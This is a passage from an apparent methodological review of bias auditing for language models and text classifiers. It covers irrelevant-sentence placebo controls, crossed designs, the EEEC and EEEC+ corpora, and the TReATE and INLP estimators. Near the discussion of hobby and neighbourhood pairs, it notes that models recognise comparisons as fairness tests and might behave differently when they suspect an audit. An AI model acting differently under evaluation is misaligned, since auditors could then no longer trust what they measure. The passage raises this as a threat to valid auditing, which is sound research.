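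The answers that changed most were also more likely to be wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a randomly chosen correct answer was more stable than a randomly chosen wrong one about 82% of the time. Agreement among repeated answers to the unchanged question predicted correctness almost as well, at 79%. This suggests that many of the changes occur where the model was already uncertain. Auditors can therefore expect an irrelevant sentence to change more answers in borderline cases than in clear ones.

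The reaction ranges from almost nothing to a large loss of accuracy, depending on the model, the task and the added text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest closed model in the table, is well behind the best models of December 2026. These figures may not hold for newer models, so anyone auditing one should measure its reaction directly, on the texts used in the audit.

### Why a drop in accuracy is not a noise floor

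Most of these studies are robustness tests, which compare each output with a known correct answer. A bias test compares two outputs with each other, and there may be no correct answer, as with the anger scores in the Equity Evaluation Corpus.

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about patients correctly, and adding an irrelevant sentence turns 60 right answers wrong and 60 wrong answers right. Accuracy is still 80%, so a robustness test that measures only accuracy would show no effect. But 120 answers, or 12%, have changed. An auditor who swaps the patient's gender and counts changed answers should compare the result with that 12%.

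A drop in accuracy therefore gives only a lower limit on how many answers changed. When Codex went from 95% to 72.4%, at least about 23% of its answers changed. Accuracy also leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another and score shifts too small to change the answer.

On the other hand, a model can lose a lot of accuracy without any error in the bias estimate. If the loss is the same on both texts of a counterfactual pair, it cancels, as it did with the shop sentence. Robustness tests rarely include such pairs, so they can't show whether the loss is equal.

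The added sentences also differ in purpose, since a bias control needs one that is as inert as possible, while robustness researchers often look for one that misleads the model. Jia and Liang distinguish oversensitive models, which treat two inputs with the same meaning as different, from overstable models, which treat two statements with different meanings as the same, for instance because both mention a quarterback and a bowl game. Their sentences exploit overstability, whereas a bias control is mainly meant to detect oversensitivity. The fall from 75% to 36% is therefore a poor guide to how a model would react to a remark about a shop's opening hours.

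Unrelated text usually did less harm than misleading or on-topic text in the studies that tested both, but the off-topic sentences still lowered Codex's score by about 14 points. Many of those sentences contained a number, which is likely to matter in an arithmetic problem. The same sentences might have much less effect in a sentiment task.

### Classifiers that score the output

If the audited model writes free text, the auditor often uses a second model to score it, and that model can also react to irrelevant wording. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) tested two such classifiers in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. One rated sentiment and the other rated regard, meaning how favourably a text portrays a person or group.

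They took 500 texts that language models had written from openings in BOLD, a bias benchmark based on Wikipedia. They then made ten noisy copies of each text by swapping or deleting words at random. These are the shares of texts that the classifiers rated as negative:

| Version of the texts | Negative regard | Negative sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.2% | 13.6% |
| 20% word swaps | 24.1% | 13.3% |
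| 20% word deletions | 22.9% | 12.2% |

For 500 texts, the deletions reduced the number of negative regard ratings by about 12 and negative sentiment ratings by about 7. These are net changes, so more individual ratings may have changed. Deletion isn't a clean placebo, because it can remove the word that made a text negative. Swapping keeps every word, and its effect was less than half as large for regard and less than a quarter as large for sentiment.

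Shifts of this size matter for a bias estimate if they affect one group more than another. If a model wrote more garbled sentences about women than about men, the regard classifier might rate the texts about women as less negative for that reason alone. An auditor can isolate the scorer's reaction by adding the irrelevant sentence to the finished text. Adding it to the prompt instead tests the whole process, including any change in what the audited model writes.

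Cao and colleagues found a much larger effect when they raised GPT-2's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks words. They had GPT-2 continue five openings about Islam, and the share of continuations that the classifier rated as negative rose from 4.6% at a temperature of 0.5 to 15.6% at 1.0. Much of that increase could be a real change in what GPT-2 wrote, but an auditor who compared scores from two studies with different temperatures could easily mistake the effect of temperature for a difference in bias.

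A scorer can also be biased. When Ribeiro and colleagues gave sentiment classifiers neutral sentences such as "I am a black woman", the commercial systems rated them as neutral. But one research model always rated sentences negative if they contained "black" or "gay", and positive if they contained "Asian" or "straight". Running the scorer on neutral counterfactual pairs would reveal this fault, but an irrelevant sentence wouldn't, because it would be the same for every group.

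### When the irrelevant sentence is the treatment

Some experiments measure the effect of the irrelevant sentence itself, which should be zero if the model ignores the sentence. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) did this with language models acting as judges, using an existing benchmark called CoBBLEr. The judge chose the better of two answers, labelled "System Star" and "System Square". The researchers added an irrelevant remark about one system, such as "System Star likes to eat apples and oranges", then repeated the comparison with the remark made about the other system.

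They call the result attentional bias. Let A = 0 if the remark is about the first answer and A = 1 if it is about the second, and let Y = 0 or Y = 1 be the judge's choice of the first or second answer. The score is

S = P(Y = 0 when A = 0, and Y = 1 when A = 1)

A judge that chooses at random would pick the answer with the remark both times in 25% of pairs (0.5 × 0.5). GPT-3.5 did so in 0.1% of pairs and GPT-4 in 0.7%, or about 40 of 6,000.

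In the same experiment, Sumita and colleagues replaced the remark about fruit with a statement that 80% of people preferred one of the answers, which serves as something like a positive control. GPT-3.5 scored 0.524 and GPT-4 scored 0.214 on the same formula. The method can therefore detect a judge that follows an added statement, which makes the near-zero scores for the fruit remark more convincing.

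Only 71.3% of GPT-3.5's replies had the required format, but its score was still only 0.004 when the researchers also accepted other replies that clearly named one of the answers. They attribute the badly formatted replies to distraction, but that conclusion requires a comparison with the same task without the remark.

One weakness of the formula as a placebo test is that random variation raises the score, just as it raises a count of changed answers. A judge that ignores the remark but picks the first answer only 90% of the time has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 instead of zero.

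The other weakness is that the score counts only reactions in favor of the answer with the irrelevant remark. A judge that always rejected that answer would score zero despite reacting to every remark. Subtracting the share of pairs in which the judge rejects that answer both times would fix both problems. The inconsistent judge's expected score would then be 0.09 − 0.09 = 0, and the judge that always rejects the answer with the remark would score −1.

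## Writing the sentences and placing them in the text

Models react more strongly to some irrelevant sentences than to others, so auditors need to choose theirs carefully. They also need to place the sentences so that none is more common with one gender or label. They write candidates, check them, assign them to texts at random, and then score each text with and without its sentence for each gender.

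### Writing candidates

A good irrelevant sentence mentions no people, expresses no emotion, gives no information about the outcome and suits the kind of text it goes into. "My wife drove me here" suggests the speaker's gender, and "The nurse was busy" mentions an occupation that people associate with women. Even a gender-neutral word like "visitor" adds another person whom the model could take a pronoun to refer to.

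Whether a sentence carries information about the outcome depends on the task. "The clinic is on the second floor" is harmless in a question about pain medication, but could matter if the question is whether a patient with a broken leg can attend alone. Similarly, numbers that would be fine in a film review are risky in an arithmetic problem.

The genre of the text matters because an irrelevant sentence that stands out may look like a clue. "The shop on the corner opens at nine" could pass in a personal anecdote but would be strange in a medical record, where "The clinic moved to a new building last year" fits better.

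Wu and colleagues go further and require the added sentence to stay within the broad topic of the question without revealing or contradicting the answer. They put "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. A bias auditor should probably use less closely related sentences, since on-topic sentences hurt performance more than off-topic ones in the arithmetic experiments by Shi and colleagues. Matching the genre of the text while avoiding the subject of the decision seems a reasonable compromise.

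Language models can write candidates quickly, but they repeat themselves, and twenty near-copies are little more useful than one sentence. Wu and colleagues filtered out repeats by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. To set a threshold, they had GPT-4.1 write 50 paraphrases of each of 30 sentences and measured how similar the paraphrases were to each other. About 95% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8124, so they kept a new sentence only if its similarity to the earlier ones was below that.

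### Checking that the sentences are irrelevant

An auditor can check a sentence by trying to guess the attribute and the label from it alone. Wu and colleagues did this for topic, showing a small language model only the added sentence and asking which of six kinds of task it belonged to. The model chose the intended kind about 96% of the time. To measure gender bias, the auditor would instead ask whether the sentence comes from a text about a woman or a man, and hope for an accuracy near 50%.

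The same check can catch mistakes in placement. The auditor deletes everything except the irrelevant sentences from the finished dataset, then trains one simple classifier to predict gender from them and another to predict the label. With 1,000 test texts, a gender classifier performing at chance will usually score between 47% and 53%.

Splitting a counterfactual pair between the training and test sets can hide a real leak. Suppose both texts contain the same sentence, and the woman's version goes into the training set and the man's into the test set. The classifier then learns to link the sentence to women and gets the man's text wrong, which can push accuracy below 50%.

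*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which trains classifiers to detect demographic groups from a model's internal representations, avoids this by keeping the members of each pair on the same side of the split. It does the same with all sentences that share a context, such as the same profession in the same template. It also includes neutral sentences, with words such as "person" in place of "man" or "woman", and gives them random labels. An auditor can similarly shuffle the gender labels and repeat the check to see how high the accuracy gets by chance.

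Human raters can catch hints that a classifier misses. The auditor can show them each sentence alone and ask them to guess the person's gender, then show it with the actual question and ask whether it should affect the answer. If 20 raters guess at random, at least 15 will agree on a gender about 4% of the time, so about two of 50 harmless sentences would look suspicious. The auditor can drop these. If some texts will contain several irrelevant sentences, the raters should see those combinations too, as raters did in Tetlock and Boettger's study.

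The last check is whether the sentences shift the model's output systematically in one direction. In the neutrality test by Wu and colleagues, the change in the number of correct answers centred near zero for all 26 models. The change would have tended to be positive if the sentences had revealed answers, and negative if they had made the models less accurate.

The change on a single question is weak evidence of a sentence's effect. If a model gets a question right half the time, two batches of 30 answers to the identical prompt will typically differ by about four correct answers. The average over many questions is more informative, but a sentence that helps on some questions and hurts on others can leave it almost unchanged. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't prove each sentence neutral.

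A bias auditor who reuses the same sentences in many texts can check whether each one shifts the score on average. If a sentence's effect varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average over 400 texts has a standard error of 0.0025, which is precise enough to detect a systematic shift of 0.01. A sentence that shifts the score is still usable if the shift is the same for both genders, because it then cancels within pairs. But the shift may mean that the sentence carries information about the outcome, and it is usually easier to replace the sentence than to find out why.

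The auditor should finish this screening before the audit and use separate texts for it. Dropping a sentence later because it produced a false gender effect would remove the failures the placebo test is meant to find.

### Assigning sentences to texts

Both members of a counterfactual pair should get the same sentence in the same place, because everything except the attribute should match. Datasets often break this rule. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) documents such differences in an existing bias dataset. In a military recruitment scenario, the text about a Black woman reads "this young woman, while young, has great potential", while the text about a White woman reads "this young person, has great potential". Among the 60-year-old recruits, the White woman is called "elderly" and the Black woman "young". Typing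 errors also correlate with race and gender. Filling fixed templates with a program prevents most of these differences.

The auditor should assign sentences to texts at random, independently of both attribute and label. To do this, the auditor shuffles all texts that share a label and adds each sentence to the same number of them. If the texts don't come in pairs, the auditor does this separately for each combination of label and gender. With 100 texts per group, exactly 50 can then contain an irrelevant sentence, whereas flipping a coin for each text could give anywhere from about 40 to 60.

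It is also worth varying the sentence's position, because a result from one position may not hold for another. Wu and colleagues put their sentences at the start, as did Yang and colleagues. Jia and Liang put theirs at the end, and Shi and colleagues put theirs just before the question. It is best not to place the sentence between the mention of a person and the pronoun that refers to them, since that could make the pronoun harder to resolve.

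Some models read only a limited amount of text. The emotion classifiers that Feder and colleagues trained read at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). If a text already has 28 tokens, adding a ten-token sentence at the start cuts off the last few. The model's output may then change because of the missing words instead of the added ones.

The number of irrelevant sentences matters because models tend to react more to larger changes in the text. Yang and colleagues tested a small Llama model on paraphrases of 100 clinical cases. When the paraphrase changed 5% of the tokens, the model changed its answer about whether the patient could manage at home in 6% of cases. When the paraphrase changed 60% of the tokens, it did so in 14%. An auditor could add one, two and four different sentences and see whether the estimated gender effect changes with the number of sentences. If it does, the auditor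 needs to find out whether the estimator is wrong or the model really treats gender differently in longer texts.

### The crossed design

To separate the model's reaction to the sentence from its reaction to gender, the auditor needs four versions of each text:

| | Sentence absent | Sentence present |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | W0 | W1 |
| Man | M0 | M1 |

Each symbol stands for the model's score on that version. The auditor can then compute four quantities and average each of them over the texts:

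- gender effect without the sentence: W0 − M0
- gender effect with the sentence: W1 − M1
- reaction to the sentence: [(W1 − W0) + (M1 − M0)] / 2
- change in the gender effect: (W1 − M1) − (W0 − M0)

In the earlier example where the gender gap really shrank, the scores were 0.63 and 0.60 without the shop sentence and 0.53 and 0.52 with it. The gender effect is 0.03 without the sentence and 0.01 with it, a change of −0.02. The reaction to the sentence is −0.09. An auditor who had only W0 and M1 would see a difference of 0.11 and couldn't tell how much of it came from gender.

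The whole procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
S = list of screened sentences, fixed before the audit

for each label:
    shuffle the base texts that have this label
    deal out sentences from S, positions (start or end)
        and doses (1, 2 or 4 sentences) in equal shares

for each base text b:
    pick one woman's name and one man's name
    for each gender g:
        plain = b with the name and pronouns for g
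        added = plain with b's sentences at b's position
        record b, g, "absent",  score(plain)
        record b, g, "present", score(added)
```

The two names stay the same with and without the sentence, because a new name would be a second change. If the model samples its answers, the auditor should score each version several times and average the scores.

Some estimators work on ordinary texts that don't come in pairs. To test one, the auditor can give it one randomly chosen version of each text and use all four versions to compute the reference effect.

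Crossed designs can get much larger. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) combines 15 descriptions of a student with nine amounts of background information and ten counselling situations. With ten variations of each vignette, that makes 13,500 texts. The added information includes grades and attendance, so it is relevant and can't serve as a placebo. But every description appears with every amount of it, so the researchers can see whether bias depends on how much other information the model is given.

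The neutral description in that study, "a student", is shorter than the labels that add race and gender, so comparing it with them mixes the effect of the label with the effect of adding words. Comparing two labels of the same form, such as those for Black and White girls, largely avoids this problem.

### The Enriched Equity Evaluation Corpus

Two public corpora already contain irrelevant sentences, but their creators added them for other reasons. Feder and colleagues built the Enriched Equity Evaluation Corpus because the sentences in the original Equity Evaluation Corpus were too short and uniform for training a classifier. A classifier trained on only a few examples that differ in a name and an emotion word can memorise which emotion words go with which label and learn nothing else.

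Feder and colleagues expanded the eleven templates to 42 and produced 33,738 texts. The median length rose from 6 words to 14. Many templates open or close with a phrase about a place, a time or a family member, and some of the emotion words fit more than one emotion. They also wrote thirteen non-informative sentences and put them before or after the template text.

They made three of the thirteen sentences five times as likely as the others under each label, to give the classifier something useful to learn besides names and emotion words. The sentences are therefore distractors in the training data, not a placebo arm.

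They would fail the check that tries to predict the label from the sentence alone. Suppose four labels are equally common and each has its own three favoured sentences. Someone who sees only the irrelevant sentence and guesses the label that favours it will be right about 61% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The placement of the sentences makes them informative about the label, even though their meaning is "non-informative".

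Each text has a gender counterfactual and a race counterfactual. "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" becomes a sentence about Dan for gender and about Nia for race, with everything else unchanged. No text has a matching version without the irrelevant sentence, so half of the crossed design is missing.

The corpus comes in three versions, in which the correlation between gender and label is 0.001, 0.074 or 0.245. The sentences appear more often with certain labels, so their link to gender also strengthens as that correlation rises. This makes the corpus a demanding test for estimators that work without pairs. To get a placebo arm, an auditor would have to redraw the sentences regardless of label and add copies of the texts without the sentences.

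### EEEC+

Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, extended the corpus to create EEEC+. Each text consists of an informative sentence, with slots for the person and the emotion, and a non-informative one that carries no emotion and doesn't mention the person. They had GPT-3.5 write the two kinds separately and reviewed them by hand. They kept 242 informative and 102 non-informative sentences and combined them at random.

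Their prompt for the non-informative sentences included "It's not clear which route was taken" as a good example and "The situation had degenerated and was now terrifying" as a bad one. Another good example, "What had to happen happened, as the news reminded us every day", sounds rather ominous for a neutral sentence.

The paper illustrates the design with a pair of texts. The first begins "Heidi found her in an amazing situation, offering solace during a personal crisis" and continues with the irrelevant sentence, "The factory workers collaborated to meet production deadlines." The counterfactual changes "Heidi found her" to "Hugh found him" and leaves the factory sentence unchanged.

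The factory sentence works reasonably well. Some readers may picture the workers as men, and "collaborated" is mildly positive, but both texts contain the sentence, so a constant effect cancels. The other sentence is weaker. Lemberger and Saillenfest had instructed GPT-3.5 to put no emotional information outside the emotion slot, yet "solace" and "personal crisis" passed the manual review. "Found her" should presumably be "found herself", and as written it suggests a second woman. Even careful reviewers miss such problems, so it helps to combine their judgement with the other checks.

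| | Equity Evaluation Corpus | Enriched corpus | EEEC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 8,640 | 33,738 | 40,000 per version |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | 13 | 102 |
| Placement | – | linked to the label | random |
| Purpose | – | more for the classifier to learn | more varied texts |

EEEC+ is closer to what a placebo test needs. Its irrelevant sentences are combined at random with the rest of the text, so they should be about equally common under every label, even in the "aggressive" version for gender, in which 80% of the joyful texts and 20% of the others are about women. EEEC+ also has 102 irrelevant sentences instead of 13, so the results depend less on any one of them.

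But here too, every text includes an irrelevant sentence, so an auditor who also wants texts without one has to create them by deleting it. That is easy, because the irrelevant sentence is always separate from the one about the person.

### Control sentences from published audits

Yang and colleagues used irrelevant sentences as a control. They placed the same sentence at the start of every text in a dataset, with a different sentence for each of the three datasets. None of the three sentences is perfectly neutral.

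The control sentence for clinical cases was "A family member came with me to the appointment." A companion may suggest that the patient is frail or seriously ill. The word "appointment" is a larger problem, because one of the questions was whether the patient should visit a clinic or an emergency department, and an existing appointment bears on the answer. In one case, a 28-year-old whose arms sometimes ache after a sneeze asks whether to worry. The original text mentions no appointment, so the control sentence adds a medical fact.

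For questions about pain treatment, the sentence was "This patient record has been reviewed." This could suggest that a professional has checked the record, which might make the patient's account of pain more believable. It could also suggest that somebody has already made a decision. For short biographies, the sentence was "This profile has been viewed", which is probably the safest of the three because it gives no obvious reason to prefer professor over nurse.

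Such hints matter more when the sentence is used to set a noise floor than in a crossed design. Yang and colleagues compared each original text with the same text plus the sentence, so the sentence's effect doesn't cancel out. If the sentence carries real information, the noise floor is too high and may hide a gender effect. They point out the same problem with paraphrases of clinical texts, where a small change of wording can shift the emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable.

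"The form has two pages" or "It is a weekday today" might work better for the clinical cases. The auditor should test these as well, and raters should see them together with the medical question. Using ten or twenty sentences instead of one would also show whether the result depends on a particular wording.

### A whole sentence or a single detail

Adding a whole sentence changes a text more than most attribute swaps do. The sneezing case has 58 tokens, and changing the patient's gender alters one of them, or 1.7%. The sentence about the family member adds about ten tokens, or 17%. If the sentence changes the model's output more than the gender swap does, the difference in size could be the reason.

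A smaller control is an irrelevant word in the same place as the attribute word. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserts "standing" where other versions of the text have "White" or "Black", and subtracts its effect from theirs. This matches the length and position of the change, but may not match how unusual the wording sounds, which Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect is the problem with "White". A single control word can also have quirks of its own, so using several would be better, such as "seated", "waiting" and "nearby".

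The auditor can also change an irrelevant detail already in the text. Yang and colleagues raised the patient's age by one year, for instance from 28 to 29, and asked the model whether the patient was male. This changes very little, but the auditor should avoid steps such as 17 to 18 or 64 to 65, which can have legal or medical consequences.

*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) uses short statements as controls. Its prompts normally hint at a person's group through cultural details. The neutral version replaces these details with statements such as "Person A has a blue pen" and keeps the structure of the rest of the prompt. The benchmark also balances which person gets which cultural detail, so that a model's preference for Person A isn't mistaken for a preference for a group. Many people associate blue with boys, so a grey pen might be a safer choice.

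Personal details are harder to make irrelevant than remarks about a building or the weather. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) includes pairs of candidates who differ only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. A neighbourhood can reveal a lot about race and income, and many hobbies are more common in one gender. Such pairs can also look like a test. When asked what the comparison was for, models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, as often as when the candidates differed in a demographic attribute. A model that behaves differently when it suspects an audit could do so with both kinds of pair, and the control would then not measure its ordinary reaction to small changes.

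The control should generally make the same kind of change as the attribute edit. If the auditor replaces "man" with "woman", the best control replaces one irrelevant word with another. If the auditor inserts "Black", the best control inserts an irrelevant adjective, and if the auditor adds "The patient is a woman", it adds an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

This applies when the auditor wants to compare the sizes of two reactions. A whole sentence is often more useful for testing whether an estimator confuses gender with the surrounding text, because an estimator that correctly ignores a single word may still fail when a longer sentence strongly influences the score.

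## Testing an estimator where the true effect is known

Irrelevant sentences are most useful for testing estimators that work without counterfactual pairs. Researchers build a corpus that has true pairs and leave irrelevant sentences in it. They compute the reference effect from the pairs, withhold the pairs from the estimator, and compare its estimate with the reference effect. Feder and colleagues ran this test on their Enriched Equity Evaluation Corpus, and Lemberger and Saillenfest ran a similar one on EEEC+.

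### The estimators in CausaLM

The mood classifier gives each text x a list of probabilities p(x), one for each mood. Let |p − q| be the sum of the absolute differences between two such lists. It runs from 0 for identical lists to 2 for lists with no overlap, and a value of 0.02 means that one percentage point of probability has moved between moods. In Feder and colleagues' test, the reference effect of gender is

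(1/N) × Σ |p(text i about a woman) − p(text i about a man)|

Unlike their formal definition, this takes absolute values before averaging, so it is an unsigned effect.

CONEXP, short for "conditional expectation", is a plain group comparison that uses the same distance:

|average p(women's texts) − average p(men's texts)|

The true positive rate (TPR) gap compares accuracy instead of probabilities. For each mood, it takes the absolute difference between the share of women's texts with that mood that the classifier gets right and the same share for men's texts. It then adds up these differences over the moods. If swapping the gender lowers the probability of the correct mood from 0.95 to 0.75, the classifier is still right, so the TPR gap doesn't change.

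The other two estimators work on BERT's representation, the list of numbers that BERT produces from a text and passes to the classifier. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the earlier method by Ravfogel and colleagues, removes from this representation the directions that linear classifiers use to predict gender. The auditor compares the mood predictions before and after the removal.

A small invented case shows how this could go wrong. Suppose a representation has only two coordinates, one for gender and one for the presence of a shop sentence, and women's texts contain the sentence more often. The gender classifier will use both coordinates, perhaps in the direction (0.8, 0.6). For a woman's text with the sentence, removing that direction gives

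(1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.12, 0.16)

where 1.4 is 1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6. If the mood score depends only on the sentence coordinate, with a weight of 0.10, it falls from 0.10 to 0.016. INLP would report a gender effect of 0.084 for a model that ignores gender. Retraining the mood classifier afterwards might recover part of the lost information, but not all of it, since only one coordinate is left.

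TReATE, the "textual representation-based average treatment effect", is the estimator that Feder and colleagues propose. It has four steps:

1. Train a mood classifier on ordinary BERT.
2. Train a copy of BERT further so that it forgets gender.
3. Train a second mood classifier on the copy.
4. Run both classifiers on the same texts and average the distance between their predictions.

In symbols, with p_forget for the second classifier,

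TReATE = (1/N) × Σ |p(text i) − p_forget(text i)|

In the second step, the copy continues with BERT's original training tasks, such as guessing hidden words, and an extra layer tries to guess the gender. The training objective is to minimise

L = L_BERT + L_control − λ × L_gender

where each L is the error on a task and λ, which was 1 here, sets the weight of forgetting. The minus sign rewards the network for making the gender guess fail, while the extra layer itself still learns to guess as well as it can. The optional control term rewards the network for keeping some other concept, such as race.

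### Results in balanced and biased data

Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on three versions of the corpus, in which the attribute had almost no correlation, a mild one or a strong one with the mood label:

| Attribute and data | Reference | TReATE | CONEXP | INLP | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 | 0.003 |
| Gender, mild bias | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 | 0.014 |
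| Gender, strong bias | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 | 0.003 |
| Race, balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 | 0.002 |
| Race, mild bias | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 | 0.012 |
| Race, strong bias | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 | 0.049 |

TReATE is closest to the reference in every row, with an average error of about 0.025. The TPR gap is on a different scale, so only its pattern across rows can be compared with the reference. For gender, the TPR gap is the same in the balanced and strongly biased data, although the reference more than doubles from one to the other.

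Two confidence intervals in the journal version contain errors. For CONEXP on race in balanced data, the estimate is 0.08 and the interval is printed as 0.02 to 0.014. The upper limit is probably a misprint for 0.14, which would centre the interval on 0.08 and fit the paper's remark that CONEXP overestimates the effect here. An estimate of 0.008 with an interval from 0.002 to 0.014 would also be centred, but it would require two misprints and contradict the remark. For TReATE on race with mild bias, the limits 0.048 and 0.032 are in the wrong order.

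The comparison is unfair to CONEXP, which averages the changes before taking the absolute value. Positive and negative changes cancel in CONEXP but not in the reference effect.

This probably explains much of CONEXP's worst result, which comes from a separate experiment on product and movie reviews. Feder and colleagues deleted all the adjectives from each review and measured how much a sentiment classifier's output changed. In the balanced data, the reference effect was 0.397 and CONEXP gave 0.01. Deleting "lovely" should make a review less positive and deleting "terrible" should make it less negative, so the signed average should be near zero.

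A CONEXP of only 0.057 for gender under strong bias is harder to explain. If mood and gender are correlated in the test texts too, an accurate classifier should give the two groups clearly different averages, whether or not it uses gender.

INLP is far off in every row, but its error does not grow with the bias. For gender, the error stays almost constant at 0.227, 0.218 and 0.227, and for race it falls from 0.577 in the balanced data to 0.305 under strong bias. Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP is off because it also deletes correlated concepts. The label-linked irrelevant sentences are an obvious candidate, but if they were the cause, the error should grow with the bias, as their link to gender does.

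Most of INLP's error therefore seems to come from something already present in balanced data, possibly the classifier. For INLP, Feder and colleagues used logistic regression on a single summary vector from BERT, whereas their usual classifiers were neural layers that also used the vectors for individual words. If the predictions before the removal came from the usual classifier, part of the measured effect is the difference between the two kinds of classifier. Running the logistic regression without removing anything would show how large that part is.

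### Is 0.046 close to 0.014?

Feder and colleagues cite race in balanced data as a case where TReATE performs well even though the true effect is close to zero. This is fair in absolute terms, since the reference of 0.014 means that changing the race moves 0.7 percentage points of probability, and the estimate of 0.046 corresponds to 2.3 points. But the estimate is more than three times the reference, and an auditor who had only the estimate couldn't tell whether there was a small racial bias or none.

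TReATE overestimates the effect in five of the six rows, and in those five its confidence interval doesn't overlap the reference's. These intervals reflect only the variation between texts. Feder and colleagues list a single random seed, so their results don't show how much the estimates would change if they retrained the networks.

TReATE compares two separately trained classifiers, which would disagree a little even if the second had forgotten nothing. Because TReATE counts every disagreement as positive, these small differences add up to a noise floor. Feder and colleagues define a good control for this, TReATE(O, MLM), but report no value for it. They train a copy of BERT further on the same data without the forgetting task, build a classifier on it, and compare that classifier with the original one. A result of 0.04 would mean that almost all of the 0.046 is noise, while 0.005 would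 mean that most of it comes from the forgetting task.

They did compare the forgetting copy with the copy that had only the extra training, and reported results very similar to the main ones. But noise alone would produce the same pattern, because if three classifiers differed only through random variation in training, any two of them would be about equally far apart.

Indirect evidence suggests that forgetting matters when the bias is strong. Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on the strongly biased gender data and tested them on balanced data. Accuracy was 92.4% with ordinary BERT, 91.8% with a copy given extra training without forgetting, and 97.1% with a copy that had forgotten gender. The figures for race were nearly the same. Forgetting evidently removed something harmful that the extra training left in place. But two classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree on many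 texts, so these results don't measure the noise floor.

The experiments on review topics provide another clue. Here the attribute was a topic, meaning a group of words that tend to occur together, and the copy of BERT had to forget whether a review contained more of it than the typical review. The movie topic typically made up about 28% of a movie review and 0.3% of an electronics review. Forgetting it should therefore make little difference to electronics reviews. These are TReATE's estimates for the two kinds of review:

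| Data | Movie reviews | Electronics reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.207 | 0.140 |
| Mild bias | 0.260 | 0.204 |
| Strong bias | 0.605 | 0.272 |

Feder and colleagues point out that the effect is largest for movie reviews, as expected. But in the balanced data, the estimate for electronics reviews is two thirds as large, which is a lot for a topic that hardly occurs in them. Topics have no true pairs, so we don't know that the true effect on electronics reviews is zero. The classifier may use the absence of movie words. Forgetting the topic could also make the sentiment of a camera review harder to detect, because "bad" is among the topic's ten most typical words. Still, the figures suggest that TReATE's floor can be well above 0.046 on longer, more natural texts.

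Forgetting an attribute also differs from switching it, as Feder and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the probability of joy is 0.55 for a text about a woman and 0.45 for the same text about a man, with one other mood making up the rest. The reference effect is 0.20. A classifier that had forgotten gender might assign joy 0.50 in both cases, and TReATE would then be 0.10.

More generally, let d be the distance between the predictions for the woman and the man, and let q be the probability that a text is about a woman, given everything else in it. If the second classifier predicted the weighted average of the two, the expected distance would be

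q × (1 − q) × d + (1 − q) × q × d = 2q(1 − q) × d

which is at most d/2. So for this ideal classifier, TReATE should be no more than about 0.043 for gender in balanced data and 0.007 for race, instead of the observed 0.125 and 0.046. Real classifiers don't have to settle on the average, so this doesn't prove that the excess is noise. But it means that an estimate equal to the reference could be partly luck, with noise making up for an effect that forgetting captures only in part.

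The adjective experiment avoids this problem because its reference effect comes from comparing texts with adjectives to texts without them. TReATE's estimates were slightly too low in all three versions, for example 0.385 against 0.397 in the balanced data. This close match is the best evidence that the method can work, although a noise floor could be improving the match here too.

### EEEC+ and the opposite result

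Lemberger and Saillenfest use an estimator that switches the attribute instead of forgetting it, and doesn't train a second classifier. They split BERT's representation of a text into a part that a linear classifier could use to predict gender and a part that contains no such information. For a two-valued attribute, the first part is a single direction out of 768. They keep the second part unchanged and use linear regression to predict from it what the first part would be for a text about the other gender:

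new gender part = W × (rest of the representation) + b

The regression learns W and b from real texts about people of that gender. The estimated effect is the average distance between the classifier's predictions for the original and altered representations. Information from an irrelevant sentence should mostly stay in the part of the representation that doesn't change.

They use half the sum of the absolute differences, so their figures have to be doubled for comparison with those of Feder and colleagues:

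| Attribute and data | Reference | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced | 0.159 | 0.013 |
| Gender, strong bias | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| Race, balanced | 0.161 | 0.020 |
| Race, strong bias | 0.192 | 0.211 |

If the reference is right, the estimate in balanced data misses more than 90% of the gender effect. Lemberger and Saillenfest say an estimate near zero is expected for an unbiased classifier. But if this classifier has no gender bias, the reference effect of 0.159 needs an explanation.

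This is probably because their reference is unsigned and the true pairs differ in more than gender. To turn a text about Heidi into one about a man, the program replaces her name with one of ten men's names, and BERT may represent "Hugh" and "Heidi" differently in many ways besides gender. An unsigned average counts all of the resulting changes. The reference for race is almost identical to the one for gender, which is easier to explain if both mostly measure the effect of replacing a name than if each measures a separate bias.

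A simple placebo test could settle this by replacing Heidi with Claire, who is on the same list of White women's names, and changing nothing else. If the predictions still move by about 0.15, the reference is mostly a noise floor and 0.013 may be close to the true gender effect. If they move by only 0.02, the estimator has missed a large effect. It would also help to keep the signs until after averaging when computing the reference.

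The reference effects of Feder and colleagues also involve new names, but the problem seems smaller there. Changing the race replaces the name too, and in balanced data this change moved the predictions by only 0.014. Unless their classifier for the gender experiment was much more sensitive to names, most of its gender effect of 0.086 must come from something other than the new names.

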